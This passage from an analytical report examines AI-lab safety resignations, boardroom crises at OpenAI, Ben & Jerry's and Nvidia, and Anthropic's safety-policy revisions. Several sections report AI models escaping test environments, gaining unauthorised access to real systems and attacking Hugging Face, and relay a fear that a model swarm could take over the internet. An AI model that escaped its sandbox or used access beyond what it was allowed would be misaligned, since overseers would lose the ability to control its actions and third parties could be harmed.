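Nearly a dozen employees left with Dario and Daniela Amodei within weeks, by the Journal's count, and Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, counts 14 people who eventually followed Dario. He had helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, according to TIME, had written most of its Charter. OpenAI coped well with the loss. Murati took charge of research, product and partnerships, and the company released ChatGPT two years later. But the group's new company, Anthropic, became OpenAI's strongest rival. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that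 by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly hoping for more than $1 trillion.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Lawfare reports that the company publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately.

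Leike gave his reasons for resigning at once. He wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Altman accepted the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

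Sutskever's motive is harder to establish. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists him among the researchers who resigned over safety. But he had voted to dismiss Altman six months before he resigned, then backed his return, and he might have left for that reason whatever he thought of the company's safety work. The company he co-founded in June 2024, Safe Superintelligence, is better evidence that safety motivated him. It aims to build a safe superintelligent system and sell nothing else in the meantime.

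Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to manage superintelligent systems. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have kept him from speaking about the company. In August he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were left. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

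The fourteen people who left were less than 2 percent of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, but close to half of those studying the most serious dangers. The company could easily carry on without them, and each departure left fewer colleagues who might object to the next release. Resignations over safety can therefore make a company calmer and more commercial, which is closer to amoral drift than to sudden instability.

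OpenAI may have put products ahead of safety research when allocating computing power while still taking catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence fits this explanation at least as well as Lawfare's conclusion that the company had probably stopped taking the risk seriously. Computing power is scarce, products bring in money to buy more of it, and research on systems that do not exist yet is easy to postpone. Altman had also signed the statement on extinction a year earlier.

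### Resignations and warnings in 2025 and 2026

Later departures are harder to interpret as a group because press accounts tend to combine different complaints. Summarising a Financial Times report, TechBriefly (2026) describes three people who left OpenAI between September 2025 and January 2026. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to do work that was difficult there. The economist Tom Cunningham complained of a conflict between rigorous analysis and promotion. Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress, moved to Anthropic. None of them clearly resigned over existential risk.

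In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) attributes the exits broadly to ethical concerns but notes that the exact reasons varied. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI, was worried about users who had confided in a chatbot they thought had no ulterior motives. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" in a letter CNN (2026) called cryptic, and left to write and study poetry. CNN also relayed a report that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's goal of benefiting humanity.

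Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 leaves much less doubt about motive. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) reports that he left the industry altogether. Leaving also cost him money, as NDTV reports that he went two months before his shares were due to vest. Unlike Musk or Amodei, he had no rival company to promote.

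Two more researchers soon followed. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind and warned that nobody knew how to train AI systems that deeply want what people want, according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*. In October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

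These warnings rested on actual incidents as well as private estimates of risk. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* recounts that during the summer, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investors could not check Coxon's view that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, but they could read about these incidents and expect some researchers to resign.

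Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lost enough people to slow its work. Coxon mostly damaged public goodwill towards them. His posts drew more than 100 million views, against 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg warns against treating the size of the audience as evidence that Coxon was right. Voters had already turned against data centres that year, and people often find a claim more plausible after hearing it repeatedly. Any resulting law would also bind the whole industry, so Anthropic's investors would not bear the cost alone. Anthropic still listed on the stock market that November, as NPR reported.

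### Why shared fear can hold a company together

Coxon's resignation also produced some of the best evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe drives people apart. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him but stayed in his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, also stayed. He wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If that is true and fear alone made people leave, Anthropic's most senior employees should have been the first to go.

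All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company five years after starting it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which cites Reuters' reading of the prospectus for the company's listing. Other staff have tended to stay too. Jackson (2025), in *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, reports research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, a higher share than at any other major AI laboratory.

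Money could explain some of this. Anthropic's shares rose greatly in value, which gave employees a strong reason to wait for the listing. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, but a founder with 1 percent of a $1 trillion company would still keep $2 billion. Founders who quit would also lose their place in the body that controls the founders' votes. The founders had also chosen one another, and Amodei once described them as people who "really trusted each other" and believed that larger models would keep improving and would also need alignment.

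That description suggests why the same fear divided OpenAI but has not divided Anthropic's founders, who agree about what to do as well as about the danger. Coxon accepted the danger too, and said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes better than people at OpenAI did. He left because he rejected the plan to reach superintelligence before less responsible companies could.

Concern about safety has helped Anthropic recruit. Leike, Vallone and Coxon all moved there from OpenAI. But staff who join because a company promises to be careful will judge it by that promise, and Coxon left within months. Concerned employees can also press for change without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

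### Whether a careful rival makes AI safer

A group that leaves over safety and founds a competitor adds another company to the race it was worried about. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, defended the decision to Vox in 2023 by saying that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by the need to experiment on the most advanced models, which hardly anyone outside a few rich companies can build. Amodei also argued that Anthropic could influence other companies, telling Bloomberg that if most of the industry does the right thing, untrustworthy companies have little choice but to "come along".

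Coxon called the plan a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He argued that a company trying to solve alignment at speed needs extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. Vox raised the more familiar objection that the founders' argument is convenient for people who want to raise billions of dollars. OpenAI's history also counts against that argument. Its founders feared that Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship, so they started a laboratory they considered safer. People who distrusted that laboratory then founded Anthropic and xAI.

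The disagreement depends largely on how a new company affects its rivals. In the earlier example, there was a 41 percent chance that at least one of five companies would release a dangerous system. Adding a sixth company that errs only 1 percent of the time would raise this to 41.5 percent. If the other five copied its caution and each cut their error rate from 10 percent to 5, the chance would fall to 23 percent. If the extra competition made them hurry and raised their error rates to 12 percent, it would rise to 48 percent.

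In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", with independent evaluations and coordination between companies. According to Asianet Newsable, Hassabis endorsed the idea and Altman and Musk backed parts of it. But on 28 August, weeks after its earlier models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Anthropic's models had also broken out of their test environment that summer, so a company founded over safety had not avoided the kind of failure that worried its founders.

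The founders' best reply is that staying at OpenAI might have achieved even less. Leike stayed and had his own team, which OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power, but he left because he could not get that computing power.

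## Comparable conflicts at companies without the fear of AI catastrophe

Fear of AI is so common among the people who build it that it is hard to tell how much that fear contributes to any one conflict. Companies with no mission, or with one unrelated to AI, offer a comparison. If their leaders fall out in much the same way, such conflicts can happen without anyone fearing extinction.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors

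Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To close the deal, Unilever accepted an arrangement that, as far as Fried and Reiter know, nobody had used before.

Unilever became the only shareholder of Ben & Jerry's, controlled its finances and operations, and appointed its chief executive. A separate board of eleven oversaw the company's social mission, charitable giving and brand integrity. Unilever filled two of the seats. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them. The board could block any licence of the Ben & Jerry's name that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

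These powers overlapped. Letting a local firm sell ice cream in a particular country was an operational decision, which belonged to Unilever, but also a use of the brand, which the board could veto. As Fried and Reiter describe the agreement, it did not clearly put either side in charge of such a decision.

For two decades the two sides settled their differences in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever gave way. At other times the directors considered suing Unilever for breaking the agreement. These settlements depended on both sides' willingness to compromise, and a board that elects its own members can change character without the owner having any say. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*,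 that anyone designing such an arrangement has to "imagine successors who are not as congenial".

### The decision on sales in Israel

Since the late 1980s Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it has occupied since 1967. From about 2014 activists urged the board to stop sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, focused increasingly on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements, and in October the company narrowed Zinger's licence to the State of Israel.

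Zinger went on selling in the territories, apparently because Israeli law bars a company from refusing customers because of their location. On Fried and Reiter's reading, the directors could therefore keep the ice cream out of the settlements only by ending all sales in Israel.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, insisted on adding that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not wanted that sentence, and told NBC the same day that it did not reflect their position. They also accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement. Customers and investors could now see that the board and the chief executive disagreed about what the company had decided.

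Unilever suffered most of the harm. American senators attacked the decision, Zinger sued for breach of contract, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6 percent that month, a loss of almost $10 billion. Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

It is uncertain how much of this loss came from the ice cream dispute. Unilever published disappointing results around the same time, and one of the news reports that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. The states sold almost $1 billion of securities, according to Gioino. That is less than 1 percent of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced in September 2022 that he would retire, but a report that Fried and Reiter cite links his departure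 to a debacle over the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

The evidence that the directors defeated their own aim is stronger. They had set out to end the sales, but their decision led Unilever to make them permanent. In June 2022 Unilever settled the lawsuit brought by Zinger, whose licence had six months left, by giving him ownership of everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. The directors could reply that he did not get the English trademark, or that taking a public stand mattered more to them than the sales, a possibility that Fried and Reiter mention.

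### How the directors lost their seats

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and won some concessions. That December Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. Unilever then rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that Unilever had acted reasonably. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked four of their attempts to speak about Israel on social media.

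Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the parent of Ben & Jerry's. Magnum changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

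The former directors are challenging the changes in court. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation, the charity that Ben & Jerry's funds, joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped its funding. Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation and that its changes followed the merger agreement.

In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case but let claims about corporate control proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation, as Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*. Cohen called the appointments improper and said the fight was about "the heart and soul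 of Ben & Jerry's".

If the courts uphold the new bylaws, the directors were never as secure as Fried and Reiter's term "fully insulated" implies. Fried and Reiter answer that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, behaved as though nobody could remove the directors, and that the damage happened in those years.

Another part of their argument is less convincing. They say the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned such things as sustainable farming, and that the founding documents call that mission "nonpartisan". Yet they also say the conflict between mission and profit was built in from the start. If the boycott was outside the mission, loyalty to the mission did not cause the crisis. Directors whom the owner could not remove had used their position for a cause of their own, which could happen whatever purpose a company writes into its documents.

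### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

A mission need not conflict with profit. A charitable trust that supports a school has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey for decades. The trust holds roughly 80 percent of the votes and chooses every director. Its trustees appoint their own successors, as OpenAI's directors did, so other investors cannot replace them. But the trustees' duty is to keep the school funded, and the school gets more money when Hershey earns more. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first.

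The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk has a similar arrangement. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors. One of its purposes is to give the company a stable basis for its business, which it can largely do by keeping control and deterring takeovers. Its other purposes are to support medical research, diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and scientific and humanitarian causes, all of which require dividends.

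Fried and Reiter conclude that neither company has the sharp built-in conflict they see at OpenAI, where serving the mission may mean giving up a profitable product. Suppose a new product would earn $1 billion but might seriously harm the public. A Hershey trustee thinking only of the school would ask whether lawsuits and lost customers would cost more than $1 billion. An OpenAI director would have to ask whether the product was good for humanity, and might reject it even if the company could keep the full $1 billion.

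Shareholders who share a purpose are unlikely to fight over a company's mission, but they can still fight over many other things. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the Hershey trustees' preferences can impose some costs on other shareholders. At Novo Nordisk, the foundation and the other shareholders both wanted the business to do well, but the chair and six other directors announced in October 2025 that they would step down because they could not agree with the foundation on who should sit on the board.

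### Nvidia's twelve days without its founder

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has no one charged with guarding a mission, and its shareholders elect its directors in the usual way. Its founder, Jensen Huang, had run it for 33 years when he left in November 2026. He returned within two weeks.

On 8 November the board announced an investigation into reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. The reports concerned his relationship with a data-centre executive whom American officials suspected of passing information to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset. According to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026), the board accepted his resignation on 11 November, and neither the company's securities filing nor its press release gave a reason. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress,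 interim chief executive, and a long-serving director, Harvey Jones, became its first chair.

By the next day the shares had fallen as much as 19 percent in less than a week, a loss of more than $855 billion. That was about ten times OpenAI's value in November 2023.

An open letter calling for Huang's return drew more than 150,000 signatures within days. The organisers said that over 7,500 came from current Nvidia employees, but Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) warns that nobody can verify them. Some people on the list later said they had not signed. A senior employee, Nader Khalil, wrote to the directors that "irreplaceable talent" was thinking of leaving, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *Nvidia Board Warned of 'Irreplaceable' Talent Loss in Employee Letter*. This was a weaker threat than the one OpenAI's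 directors had faced, because nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed their letter and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Jones told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, and the board turned down Huang's offer to return, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026). On Sunday 22 November, President Donald Trump publicly called for Huang's return, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. The board reinstated him unanimously the next morning.

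Nvidia said its directors were now satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead", and that input from senior government officials had convinced them he posed no national security risk. The investigation would continue, and a new committee of independent directors would oversee export controls and national security. Jones remained chair. The shares were up roughly 34 percent at midday, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

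The case closely resembles OpenAI's. Each company lost its founder or best-known leader over doubts that included his candour, and each board gave the public little explanation, appointed an insider and reversed itself under pressure. Neither company had a successor whom staff and investors would accept. The main differences are that Huang resigned, whereas OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and that US President Donald Trump joined the campaign for Huang. Trump claimed credit for the reversal, but outsiders cannot separate his influence from that of the share price, because both put pressure on the board to reverse.

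Fried and Reiter doubt that either OpenAI or Ben & Jerry's would have had its crisis under normal directors, accountable to people with money at risk. Nvidia's crisis weakens that claim, because Nvidia had normal directors and its investors lost more in a week than OpenAI's could have lost if the company had become worthless. Nvidia's directors did reverse their decision after seeing what shareholders thought, which could be taken as a sign that accountability worked. But OpenAI's directors, whom no investor could remove, reversed theirs in five days, while Nvidia's took twelve. Shareholders did not vote in either case. Both boards reversed their decisions more because each company depended on one man, and on the people who wanted him back, than because of the rules for electing directors.

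### The founders who left xAI

xAI had no independent directors with the power to overrule its founder, Elon Musk. It still lost about half of its twelve founders by February 2026, in a series of departures spread over about two years. These resignations are hard to blame on mission guardians, and they look more like ordinary turnover in an industry where experienced researchers can easily find money and work elsewhere.

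xAI is a poor example of a company free of fear, however. Musk has warned about AI for years, and one of the founders who left, Igor Babuschkin, said he would start an investment firm that supported AI safety research. The departures did not stop the company's work. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter still listed it among the rivals that were catching up with OpenAI or might have overtaken it. xAI's experience shows mainly that a founder's firm control can prevent a boardroom revolt without keeping the other founders.

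### Beliefs, unaccountable power or plain conflict

The four boardroom crises differ in who could replace the directors and in how long they lasted:

| Company | Could ordinary investors replace the directors? | Subject of the dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | No | Whether the directors could trust the chief executive | He returned after five days, and three directors left |
| Ben & Jerry's, from 2021 | No, or so everyone assumed | Sales in Israel and the occupied territories | The parent company forced the directors out after more than four years |
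| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | No, the foundation controlled the vote | Who should sit on the board | Seven directors agreed to go |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Yes | Reports about the chief executive | He returned after twelve days, and the chair stayed |

These cases can rule out some explanations, but they cannot show how often such crises happen. If every company with a sharp conflict between guardians and investors had the same chance of failing, Fried and Reiter's two failures out of three would give a 95 percent confidence interval for that chance of about 9 to 99 percent.

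Open crises look less frequent when counted per year instead of per company. Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have together operated with guardians for roughly 36 years and had two open crises, or one for every 18 years of operation. Judging whether that rate is high requires the equivalent figure for ordinary companies, which Fried and Reiter do not estimate.

The selection of cases is also skewed towards dramatic conflicts. Reporters covered the Israeli boycott for years, whereas the factory dispute of 2008 became public mainly because the directors mentioned it in a lawsuit fourteen years later. The same problem affects the ordinary companies, as Nvidia's crisis attracted attention because the company is so valuable. Fried's work as an expert witness in a related arbitration is another reason for caution, especially as many details of the Ben & Jerry's story come from Unilever's legal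 briefs.

A crisis like OpenAI's can happen without fear of extinction. Nvidia shows that it can also happen without directors whom investors cannot remove. Ben & Jerry's had such directors for two decades before its open break with Unilever, so they are not enough to cause a crisis on their own.

Ordinary conflict between people who need one another best explains why the crises began. OpenAI's directors controlled the chief executive's job, but he had the loyalty of the staff. Nvidia's directors had the same legal power, but investors and employees wanted Huang. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors had a say over the brand and Unilever had the money. But almost every company contains people who could fall out in this way, so this explanation is little help in predicting which companies will have a crisis.

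The directors' unaccountable power explains more about what happened next at Ben & Jerry's. An owner free to replace them could have done so in July 2021 and renewed Zinger's licence the same week. Unilever could not, and spent years in court. It could sustain the dispute that long because it had many other products to sell. OpenAI and Nvidia could not wait that long for a leader whom their staff and investors would accept.

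Fear of catastrophe may still affect how much directors are willing to lose. Ben & Jerry's directors imposed costs on a large corporate group that was never in danger of collapse, while OpenAI's directors risked the whole company, and Toner told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But this difference is partly due to the directors' legal powers. Ben & Jerry's directors could not dismiss the chief executive or close the business, so they could not have taken the same risk however strongly they felt.

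## Safety decisions and promises that cost investors money

Anthropic's founders have never lost control of the company, so any instability caused by fear of AI would have to take another form, such as its leaders giving up revenue that investors expected. Such a decision would support the critics only if the leaders made it out of concern about catastrophe and investors could not have foreseen it.

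### Withholding the Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not put it on general sale. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company feared what attackers would do with it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair weaknesses first. It later said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

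Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up. Reuters reporters Wang and Soni reviewed a draft of its prospectus, in which the company attributes its revenue growth to new models, so the lost sales may have been large. But computing power was scarce, and Anthropic could use any it saved on Mythos to serve customers of its other models. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

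Anthropic was worried about cyberattacks. A wave of attacks on hospitals and power grids could be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival, so the decision is better evidence of concern about safety in general than of concern about existential risk.

Investors could not have predicted from Anthropic's published rules that it would withhold its best model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The company's safety framework had never made hacking a formal risk category, although it listed hacking among the abilities Anthropic was assessing. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company removed even that reference in February 2026 without explanation. The surprise did limited damage, since Anthropic acted before any customer had come to depend on the model.

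### Refusing customers

Anthropic has also turned away business. In July 2025 it won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first advanced model allowed on the government's classified networks. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

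The Pentagon would not accept these limits. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two laws on supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The contract was worth less than 1 percent of the $35 billion that Anthropic took in over the year to September 2026. The sanctions could have cost Anthropic far more, because other companies that sell to the Pentagon might have had to stop using Claude.

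Fear of extinction had little to do with this dispute. The ban on surveillance protects civil liberties. The ban on using Claude in weapons that no human controls is closer to the fear of losing control of AI, but the risk that the model makes mistakes is enough to justify it. Investors could have known about both limits before the dispute, but they had much less reason to expect the government to treat an American supplier as a security risk.

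Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei said this had cost "significant short-term revenue" and justified it by the danger of helping China's military and intelligence services. Leaders can therefore give up money for strong convictions other than fear of AI catastrophe.

### Asking the whole industry to slow down

Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" in September 2026 looked like a bigger threat to revenue, and its stated motive was catastrophic risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which had convinced Amodei that a more capable swarm with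 the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and made the other two conditional on what others did.

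Ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The release was consistent with the wording of the essay, in which Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training, but it showed how little the essay would cost shareholders in the short run. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. The blogger Zvi, who read the prospectus's public version closely, concluded that Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own.

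Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing before the stock market listing, that others thought pacing far too timid, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown. A joint slowdown would cost Anthropic less than pausing alone, because it would also hold back competitors, but Anthropic cannot bring one about. The first step is to give evaluators full access, but Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not done this as promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

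Investors had some warning of Amodei's views. In an earlier essay, he had called for binding AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft. But he wrote in September that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, and that he had become convinced of the need for one only in the previous few months. An investor who knew his opinions in the spring could not have predicted the September proposal from them.

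In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi thinks the company sometimes accepts a near-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. Investors have nothing to monitor, because the promise takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders change their beliefs.

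### Thresholds fixed in advance

A safety framework is supposed to replace such personal judgements with rules that outsiders can read. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar documents.

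Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models from 2023 needed ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause.

This promise had an exception from the start. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, of October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as unconditional.

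The rules changed the company's behaviour. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says the policy led it to develop classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers for dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic says it did this at reasonable cost.

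With the same release, Anthropic reached ASL-3 without fully keeping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by then, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the revision of October 2024. The company later added that its current policy did set ability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the policy lacked the tests for early warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised. A linked document marking every edit discussed the dropped promise, but the summary of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention it, so an investor who read only the summary would have missed it.

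### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic replaced much of the policy on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier policy | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses, subject to the escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Security against thieves backed by a state | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
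| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required whatever competitors do |
| Competitor with better safeguards | No general promise | Anthropic tries to match them if the cost is similar |
| Reporting | Mainly about individual models | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals |

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Governments had done less than the company had hoped, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

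Holden Karnofsky, the former Open Philanthropy leader, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company into a pause or slowdown that could badly damage it, for little public benefit. The people assessing the risk therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model was not over the threshold. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Staff also disagreed about whether the written rules required ASL-3 security to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

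Anthropic argues that pausing alone would add more risk by helping careless rivals (*b*) than it would remove (*a*). Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports Jared Kaplan's remark that promises by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It accepts the logic but objects that Anthropic replaced the only rule that could have prevented a release with one that documents it. Futurism calls the reasoning a spurious justification for abandoning a central part of the policy.

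Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public scandal and admitting high risk in a report will not. They expect some competitors to weaken their own rules without adding the new reporting. The reports also rely on the company's own assessment and are independently reviewed only in narrow circumstances. But Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they conclude that an honest statement of what it will do is better than a commitment it would not keep.

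Karnofsky wrote in February that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. On 10 November 2026 the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it had. Karnofsky read the old policy as requiring a unilateral pause or slowdown once a threshold of that kind was crossed. The February version instead required Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its list. The change spared investors a very large loss nine days before the company's shares began trading.

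### Strict rules and flexible ones

The history suggests when a company will keep a costly promise. Suppose it does so only if

C < R + B

where C is the cost of keeping the promise, R is what the company would lose in trust by breaking it, and B is the value its leaders place on the danger they would avoid. Say that R is $5 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion gets built, even if the leaders care little about the danger. A pause that costs $100 billion happens only if they value the avoided danger at more than $95 billion.

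On the earlier valuation of human life, reducing the probability of extinction by about 1.2 in a million is worth that much. A leader who expects a pause to reduce the risk by that amount would pause, but one who thinks careless competitors would take the lead would see no benefit in pausing. The rule was meant to spare investors from guessing what leaders privately believe, but once following it becomes expensive, investors have to guess again.

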